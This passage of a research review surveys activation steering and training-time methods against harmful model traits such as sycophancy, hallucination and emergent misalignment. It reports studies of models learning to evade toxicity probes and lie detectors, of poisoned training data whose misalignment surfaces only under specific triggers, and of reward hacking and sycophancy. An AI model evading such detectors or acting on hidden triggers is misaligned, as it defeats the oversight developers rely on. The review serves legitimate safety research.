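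Their explanation begins with how a steering vector is made, by averaging the differences from many training examples. Suppose that two examples each give the difference (1, 0) and a third gives (−0.6, 0.8). The average is (0.47, 0.27). Its dot product with the third difference is −0.07, so adding the average pushes slightly against the trait as the third example represents it. Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when the activations with and without the trait overlapped less along the vector. A developer can check both before steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a longer study of the same data, concludes that a single straight direction is too simple to capture some behaviours, which is close to Hewitt's objection.

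These figures all come from multiple-choice tests of models from 2023 or 2024. Current models may fail less often, but before trusting any average I would want to see the share of prompts on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

### Finding the right strength

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. As strength increased, the trait score usually rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question fell from the start. Across all trials, steered answers scored 49.3 out of 100 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and about 80 for prompted answers.

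The comparison with prompting depended on the kind of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Trait score with steering | Trait score with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception and sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

A vector can apparently strengthen a disposition but can't supply the facts of a person's life, such as Marie Curie's. The harmful traits in this report are mostly dispositions, so steering is more likely to work on them. But Bas and Novak tried to increase these traits, while a developer would usually want to reduce them.

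Prompts and vectors also differ in how finely they control a trait. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) introduced PsySET, a benchmark for steering emotions and personality. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B express emotions such as anger and joy, and a judge model checked whether its open-ended answers conveyed the intended emotion.

| Method | Answers with the intended emotion | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
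|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Plain instruction | 74.6% | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Strong instruction with examples | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector at two middle layers | 74.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Strong vector at every layer | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The vector beat the best prompt only at a strength that ruined the text. But it gave smoother control, because the emotion grew steadily as the strength increased. Adding words such as "slightly" or "intensely" to a prompt changed the tone, but the success rate stayed much the same. Steering therefore has an advantage when a developer wants to make small adjustments to a trait, provided someone has found the right layers and strength.

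### Other traits shift too

The broadest measurement of side effects dates from August 2026. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each. A judge then scored every answer from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours, including the intended one. For each steered behaviour, they first found the range of strengths at which the text stayed intact, then computed

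side effect = change in the other behaviour's score per unit of strength × width of the range

Between 33% and 50% of behaviour pairs affected each other, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points and the largest exceeded one point, whereas random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. Many side effects fit one pattern, in which the model became more elaborate or more terse.

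For some pairs of behaviours, steering towards each one had opposite effects on the other. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity between two vectors can't predict both results, because it is the same whichever vector comes first. In these models, it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better with probes and a map of how activations change between layers, both learned from ordinary text. For the main side effects, this method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time. A developer could use it to decide what to test first, but it is too inaccurate to replace the tests.

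PsySET gives examples that matter more for safety. Steering Llama towards joy made it more biased, less careful with private information and less likely to correct a false claim in a question. Steering it towards anger made its language more toxic but, oddly, made it leak less private information. Steering towards agreeableness increased agreement with stereotypes. Steering can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the intended trait has nothing to do with safety. Banayeeanzade and colleagues advise evaluating safety separately after any change to the steering.

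The effect of steering can also depend on which character the model is playing. When Gilg and colleagues steered open-ended answers along a direction for the Assistant's preferences, an evil persona seemed to become more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. A vector that improves the Assistant's behavior might therefore worsen the model's behavior once it has switched to another character.

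### Twenty turns later

Most steering experiments stop after one answer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) follows Qwen3-8B through 20 turns in which it had to keep expressing one of five concepts from AxBench. The researchers counted the answers that both expressed the concept and remained fluent:

| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's new method | 93% | 80% |
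| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Best older steering method | 52% | 37% |
| Difference of means | 36% | 10% |

The difference-of-means vector, the type used for most persona vectors, performed worst of these four. The model stores activations from earlier turns and attends to them again, and under these conditions the steered model fell into repetitive loops. The system prompt lost its effect more gradually, and the text stayed fluent. With the new method, the concept appeared slightly more often as the conversation went on, so the decline came from lost fluency.

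*DIAL* (2026) reports a similar comparison of prompting and steering over ten turns. When only the first turn contained the instruction, its effect had almost vanished by the tenth. A trained form of steering that acts on every token lasted longer, scoring 0.75 overall at turn ten, compared with 0.25 for prompting. Its effect also weakened, but training it on long contexts kept the score between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout.

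So the effects of the newest steering methods can last longer than those of an instruction that appears once. However, a company could repeat the instruction at every turn, and the target in both studies was a concept, which is easier to keep up than a character trait.

### Steering three attention heads

If steering damages text because it disturbs too much at once, a smaller intervention might do less harm. In *Steering at the Source* (March 2026), Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues suspected that the residual stream was the wrong place to intervene, since it mixes the trait with everything else the model is representing. They reported that a few attention heads are largely responsible for producing a persona.

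They extracted persona vectors before and after each part of every layer and looked for the point at which the direction changed sharply and then stayed the same. This was layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. They then scored each attention head in that layer:

score of a head = (the head's part of the persona vector) · (the persona vector for all heads together)

For example, if three heads contribute (3, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0), the total is (4, 0) and the scores are 12, 4 and 0. In each real model, three heads had high scores for all six traits tested, including evil, sycophancy and humour. Switching off Qwen's high-scoring heads sharply reduced the traits that a prompt had asked for, but left coherence and general knowledge almost unchanged.

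The researchers compared places to steer by calculating the average trait score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For adding humour to Qwen, steering the three heads reached 60.7, compared with 17.8 for the residual stream at the end of a layer. Steering the heads was best in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. All three exceptions in Llama involved strengthening a harmful trait, so in that model the heads were always the best place to suppress traits, which is what a developer would normally want. The approach may be harder to use on large models, because such heads were spread over several layers in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B.

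Izawa and colleagues also found that common tests can miss the damage that steering does. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed within 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. Perplexity was also unreliable, and a test of following instructions showed the damage late. Steering studies often use such tests to show that a model's abilities are intact, and the study of activation capping used two of them. Good scores on these tests are weak evidence that a chatbot can still hold a sensible conversation.

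### Adding and subtracting traits

A company might want a chatbot that is warm without being sycophantic, which means controlling two traits at once. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, tested whether vectors for personality can be added and subtracted. They used the five dimensions that psychologists call the Big Five, such as extraversion and agreeableness, with a vector for each end of each dimension. The combined vector is

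v = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃ + …

where each α sets the strength of one trait. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Hewitt's counterexamples show that vectors don't always add up like this, but these ones did, at least on a questionnaire that the researchers had turned into everyday scenarios.

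The amount of change was less predictable. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100 as the strength increased:

| Trait | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

One unit of steering strength could change a trait's score by 81 points or by almost nothing. Dependability was already near its maximum, and Feng and colleagues think safety training made the model resist self-interest. A developer would therefore have to calibrate the strength separately for each trait.

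On a benchmark by other researchers, these vectors gave Llama-3-8B an average score of 9.60, nearly equal to fine-tuning at 9.61. Prompting scored 8.39 with a single adjective and 9.43 with a fuller description of the trait, so a more detailed prompt removes most of the vectors' advantage.

In another version, the model reads the conversation before each answer and chooses the steering strengths itself. Across six models, judges preferred its answers to unsteered ones 73% to 91% of the time. Feng and colleagues checked for lost ability using MMLU and a test of truthfulness, and found almost no change. This is only modest reassurance, given what Izawa and colleagues found about MMLU.

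### Using features to search for prompts

Internal features might also help people write better prompts. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, take a direction v for an unwanted trait and search for a short piece of text that moves the model's activation e away from it. The search maximises

−(e · v) / ‖e‖ − λ × (average surprise of the text's tokens)

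The first term rewards activations that point away from the trait, and the second penalises text to which the model assigns low probability. With the earlier toy direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a prompt that gives e = (2, 1, 0) scores −0.89 on the first term and one that gives e = (1, −2, 0) scores 0.45, so the search would rank the second prompt higher. The search starts with 100 candidates of eight tokens each and improves them over 1,000 rounds.

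One version uses a difference-of-means direction and another a direction built from SAE latents. For sycophancy, the researchers counted how often a model chose the answer that agreed with the user, where 50% is neutral:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 72.5% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Hand-written prompt | 70.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Steering vector | 54.5% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
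| Search with difference of means | 49.9% | 50.6% | 62.7% |
| Search with SAE latents | 49.8% | 50.0% | 70.7% |

A model that chose at random would also score 50%, so the neutral scores are less impressive than they look. Many of the prompts are nonsense, such as "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher." Some exploit the fact that the sycophantic answer was often labeled "A". They contain a "b", which made the model more likely to answer "B". Starting the search from a sensible sentence produced more readable prompts, but they usually worked less well.

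Using internal features also gave only slightly better results than a search without them. Averaged over sycophancy, false answers and short-sighted choices, the two searches that used them had error rates of 45.8% and 46.4%. A method in which a language model criticises and rewrites the prompt, without access to activations, had a rate of 47.4%. The rate was 55.5% for the hand-written prompt and 56.1% for the steering vector.

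### A ready-made skeptic

A vector can control a trait without being specific to it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (May 2026), Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy with vectors that weren't made for that purpose. They took the vectors from the library of roles behind the Assistant Axis, subtracted the default Assistant from each, and steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B towards a skeptic, a devil's advocate and a judge. For comparison, they made a difference-of-means vector from about 2,000 questions with sycophantic and honest answers.

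The test used 300 philosophical questions on which the user had stated an opinion. The researchers measured

sycophancy = log P(answer that agrees with the user) − log P(other answer)

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 1.01 | 3.00 |
| Change with the purpose-built vector | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Change with "skeptic" | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Change with "devil's advocate" | −0.52 | −2.27 |
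| Change with "judge" | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Average change with random vectors | −0.15 | −0.76 |

On average, the three role vectors reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the purpose-built vector in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. At the layer where the researchers steered, each role vector was nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built vector (absolute cosine similarity below 0.17), so reducing sycophancy evidently doesn't require one particular direction.

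The 98% partly reflects how easily Qwen's answers shift. Random vectors with the same strength and sign as the purpose-built vector also reduced Qwen's sycophancy, by an average of 1.10, more than half of the purpose-built vector's effect. The three roles' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average in Qwen, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma, so Gemma's 68% is better evidence that the roles themselves matter.

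The names of the roles were also a poor guide to how steering would affect the models. Steering Gemma towards a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator had only tiny effects on its sycophancy, although the names suggest it should have increased. Steering towards the scientist or the contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen it was steering away from them that reduced it, so a developer who moved a setting from one model to the other could get the opposite result.

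A change in the score doesn't always change the answer. The "judge" vector lowered Qwen's score from 3.00 to about 1.30, which still favours agreement. The share of sycophantic answers fell by only 4.4 percentage points from 84%, while the purpose-built vector lowered that share by 20.9 points.

Under the skeptic and judge vectors, Qwen still gave the right answer on all 16 true and false factual claims in a small check, so it wasn't just contradicting everything. But Kelkar and colleagues didn't test its general abilities or compare the vectors with prompting it to be skeptical.

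### What would justify steering in a product

A convincing test would fix the steering vector, layer and strength in advance, then use new conversations that resemble real ones, including long conversations, other languages and tool use. Testers would run each conversation five times: without steering, with the vector, with a random vector of the same size, with the best system prompt anyone can write, and with that prompt repeated at every turn. Judges would score every answer for the trait, for coherence and for a wide range of other behaviours, and the developer would repeat the model's full safety evaluation with steering on.

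The result to look at first is the share of conversations in which steering makes the trait worse. If this happens in none of 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, because a rate of 0.1% would produce such a clean result only about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even a rate of 0.1% would mean up to 1,000 failures in a million conversations, so the developer would also need to know how bad the failures are. The repeated prompt would be the better choice because it is simpler, unless steering clearly beat it or the two worked better together. None of the studies here comes close to a test of this size.

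No large laboratory is known to use persona steering to control a public chatbot. Anthropic and OpenAI have published steering experiments, and Anthropic has used steering to check its readings of test awareness. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the University of Toronto and Google, describes prototypes in which a vector shifts recommendations between, for instance, budget and luxury restaurants. IBM offers developers a free toolkit for building and comparing steering methods, described in *AI Steerability 360* (2026), but its availability does not show that any finished product relies on steering.

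## Can training stop a harmful trait from forming?

Steering a running chatbot works only while the developer adds the vector at every token, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the vector. If the model never acquires the harmful trait in training, nobody has to correct it later. Fine-tuning on good examples can repair a misaligned model, but the misbehaviour may return in settings that resemble the training that caused it.

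Developers can't always avoid data that encourages a harmful trait, because the same data may teach something they want. For example, in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts that were newer than its original training data. The model learned the facts but also began to hallucinate more (state invented things as if they were true). Before this training, it had no more basis for the new facts than for invented ones, so it may have learned to make unfounded statements in general.

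### Adding the trait during training

To keep a harmful trait from forming, preventative steering adds the trait's direction to the model's activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it when training ends. Lambert explains that, because the added direction already supplies the trait, the model can match the training examples without changing its weights to produce it.

A toy calculation shows why. Let m be the projection on the sycophancy direction that the model's own weights produce, c the amount the developer adds, and t the projection at which the training examples fit best. Training then reduces

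loss = (m + c − t)²

which is smallest when m = t − c. Suppose m starts at 2 and flattering examples fit best at 3. Without steering, training raises m to 3. If the developer adds 1, the total is already 3 and m stays at 2, so the model is no more sycophantic than before once the vector is gone. If the developer adds 2, training lowers m to 1.

In the experiment with new facts, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the facts from about 6% to 93%. Chen and Arditi compared two ways of returning hallucination to its original level. Steering the finished model away from hallucination cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and damaged general knowledge, while preventative steering kept accuracy at 79% and left general knowledge intact. On clean medical data, preventative steering pushed sycophancy and hallucination below their starting levels, to almost zero. The formula also predicts this, because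 clean examples fit best at the model's existing projection, so the weights offset any added push by lowering the projection.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results from a later test in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three open models on data that raised their scores for sycophancy or hallucination to between 89% and 100%, then repeated the training with preventative steering at strengths up to 3. The last column shows how often the models trained on hallucination data complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, without steering and with steering at strength 3.

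| Model | Sycophancy at full strength | Hallucination at full strength | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Most of the trait remained in five of the six cases. This may be because Tang and colleagues steered at only one layer, so the model could still learn the trait in the others. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer.

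The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. This side effect was welcome because the hallucination data had apparently weakened the models' refusals. But preventative steering against sycophancy slightly raised Llama's compliance with harmful requests, from 8.2% to 11.9%, and in every model at least two safety tests gave conflicting results on whether the steering had helped. Scores for coherence and general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these effects. Each figure comes from a single training run.

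The formula also predicts that if the developer subtracts the harmful direction during training, so that c is −1, training should raise m to 4 to compensate. Consistent with this, Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, steered Qwen2.5-7B away from a misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. In Qwen2.5-32B the rate rose from 19.2% to 28.4%. Random directions of the same length caused no increase, and the result held in three training runs at each size.

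### Removing the direction instead

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the model's entire component along a chosen direction v throughout training:

h ← h − (h · v) v

When the activations' projection onto the trait direction v is set to 0, later layers receive 0 whatever the earlier layers produce, so shifting the earlier layers' output along v doesn't reduce the loss. This means training can't compensate for the intervention, whereas it can compensate for a fixed vector added to the activations by learning an opposite shift.

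According to Drake and Eberstadt, Casademunt and colleagues used principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder to find directions, ablated them during training, and switched the ablation off before testing the model. Ablating the principal components reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. The method preserved performance on the training task, according to *geometric structure of emergent misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong. However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* points out that people have to interpret each model's features separately, which is laborious, and that nobody has tested the method across a wide range of models.

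Blocking a harmful trait can also keep the model from learning the task it is being trained on. Ablating the reckless directions, as Nadaf did, also stopped the model from learning the advice in the examples. Drake and Eberstadt suspect that removing a direction works when the harmful persona is only a shortcut to the task, as with insecure code, and backfires when the task itself draws on the persona, as with bad medical advice. But their evidence for backfiring comes from subtracting a fixed vector, and Nadaf's ablation didn't backfire on bad advice.

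A gentler variant penalises harmful features only when they grow. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, chose 20 latents in Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause and reduce misalignment when steered. For a latent that bad training strengthens, they added to the ordinary loss

penalty = λ × (activity now − activity in the original model)²

counting only increases, and for latents that bad training weakens they counted only decreases. Averaged over six subjects, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4%. That task was to give bad advice, so the models had largely kept the narrow fault without generalising it.

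### Screening the training data

A developer can also use a harmful direction to find the examples that would strengthen it. Lambert describes a score that compares each training example with what the model would have produced itself:

score = (projection of the training answer) − (projection of the model's own answer)

If a flattering answer falls at 3 along the toy direction and the model's usual answer falls at 2, the score is 1. Developers would then inspect or discard the highest-scoring examples. Lambert reports that this catches examples that a language model misses when it filters by reading the text. According to Drake and Eberstadt's summary, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that closeness between features predicts whether emergent misalignment appears, which suggests removing the examples closest to toxic features first.

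How harmful a text looks is a poor guide to what it will do in training. Drake and Eberstadt had four datasets rated for explicit harm and used each to train Qwen2.5-32B, updating all its parameters:

| Training data | Explicit harm | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

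A filter that removed the most explicit data first would have left the medical advice in place. A test of how much the persona direction lowered the loss, similar to the one OpenAI had used on GPT-4o, ranked the four datasets correctly. But even a good score for the data can't predict the result on its own, because the training method also matters. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the model on the same insecure code in other runs, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned with LoRA, but only 0.3% were when they updated every parameter.

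Feature-based filters can also discard fairly harmless text, such as Vetter and colleagues' pages about villains, which caused little misalignment in training.

A filter that misses a few bad examples could leave a trait that standard tests don't reveal. For *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code also misbehaved when asked to format their answers as Python strings.

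### Asking for the bad behaviour

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when the model is in use. This requires no access to activations. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the method against reward hacking by adding requests for code that works only on the supplied test cases. In four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the skills they were meant to learn.

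Inoculation prompting resembles preventative steering, but it uses text instead of a vector to push the model towards the trait during training. If the prompt already makes the bad answer likely, training needs to change the Assistant's default character less to produce it. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues also found that the best inoculation prompts are those that bring out the behaviour most strongly before training.

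The method works well on standard tests. It reduced the rate of emergent misalignment from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, and from 4.75% to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, according to Drake and Eberstadt. *Conditional misalignment* reports that Anthropic has used it in training its production models.

However, the model still learns the behaviour. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan and others, 2025) found that the prompt "You are evil" easily brought misalignment back in a model inoculated against insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues showed that harmless prompts can also bring it back. Their inoculated GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the system prompt called it "a direct, honest assistant". It did so especially often when the prompt encouraged political incorrectness, as Grok's had in July 2025.

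Another experiment used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to inoculate GPT-4.1 against answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, training on such answers made the model give its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of the training examples. Seven of the nine successfully inoculated models gave that name at most 1% of the time. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to close to 100%, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes triggered the same answer.

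The classroom version of the insecure-code data, which had seemed safe, has the same weakness. When Dubiński and colleagues put the test questions in a classroom setting, 7.1% of the answers from GPT-4.1 trained on this data were misaligned. The classroom setting had little effect on GPT-4o.

Inoculation causes less lingering misbehavior when the model trains on answers it wrote itself under the inoculation prompt. GPT-4.1 trained this way on false trivia answers misbehaved only when given the exact inoculation prompt, and then 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own answers, so the risk may be smaller there than in most of these experiments.

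Studies don't yet agree on which method works best. *BLOCK-EM* reports a better balance of safety and task performance than either inoculation or preventative steering. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gets better results than inoculation by mixing in examples of the model reporting on itself. Both results favour the paper's own method. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) finds that persona vectors reduce misalignment by about 95%, but recommends mixing in carefully selected safety data instead. The poisoned recipes are a reason to test any such mixture with prompts that resemble the bad data.

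### Do the directions survive bad training?

Methods that rely on a direction from the original model assume that the direction keeps its meaning as the weights change. Aneja, Mittal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Guardrails* (ICML 2026) by mapping directions for the Big Five traits, darker traits such as those of the "Dark Triad", and chatbot traits such as sycophancy. The arrangement of these directions was highly stable between aligned models and copies corrupted by fine-tuning. Unadjusted vectors from the original models could also regulate misalignment in the corrupted copies.

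Concept ablation can backfire. In one of their experiments, removing the "evil" vector raised misalignment above 40%, while amplifying it kept misalignment below 3%. The vector may encode the difference between evil and good, so a model without it may be less able to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones.

Drake and Eberstadt's results are more mixed. They built a persona vector from the original Qwen2.5-32B chat model and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. This didn't reduce misalignment, whereas removing a direction taken from the copy itself cut it from about 21% to 10%. Transfer the other way was also unreliable. A direction from a model trained on insecure code produced some misalignment in the pretrained model but none in 800 answers from the original chat model. The original trait directions may stay stable while bad training adds something they don't cover.

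### Training against a detector

Some methods go further and reward a model for keeping a detector's reading low. The model may then learn to lower the reading without changing its behaviour. In the toy example, a toxic answer has the activation (2.6, 1.8, 0), which has a projection of 3 on the probe's direction. Training could move the activation to (2, 1, 1), which has an ordinary projection of 2. If later layers learned to read toxicity from the third number, the answer would still be toxic, but the probe would miss it.

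*BLOCK-EM* provides evidence of a similar effect. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. It disappeared again when they replaced the penalised layer's activations with the original model's, so the harmful signal was still passing through that layer, apparently in features outside the 20 they had chosen. They found more features there that could steer misalignment, and penalising these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower.

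How a detector is used in training seems to affect how well it works. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested two methods on Gemma-3-1B. The first trained the model on toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss, so training could lower the score by changing the activations directly. This hardly helped, as toxic answers rose from 22% to 35%, compared with 38% without the probe. The probe also became slightly less accurate, which suggests that the model partly learned to evade it.

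In the second, the model wrote five answers to each comment, and training favoured the answer the probe scored as least toxic over the one it scored as most toxic. Because the probe only ranked finished answers, training could not directly alter the probe's reading. For comparison, the researchers also used a text classifier. Before training, 23% of answers were toxic.

| What ranked the answers | Toxic answers | AUROC of probes kept out of training | AUROC of probes trained afterwards |
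|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, toxicity stayed easier to detect after training with probes than after training with the text classifier. The study used one small model, one run per method and 100 test prompts, so it shows only that training with probes doesn't always teach a model to evade them. Wehner and Fritz cite other work which found that reinforcement learning can teach models to evade ordinary linear probes, though some other probe designs still worked. Training with lie detectors made models honest in some set-ups and taught them to evade the detectors in others.

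Preventative steering and concept ablation avoid part of the problem, because neither rewards a low detector reading. But training on the bad examples still rewards the trait, so the model may learn it through a direction other than the one being added or removed. It is therefore sensible to keep some detectors out of training and to train new ones afterwards. New detectors restored most of the accuracy lost in Wehner and Fritz's first method, but they need labelled examples. A text classifier can label toxic comments, whereas for a trait such as deceit, people may not know which answers show it.
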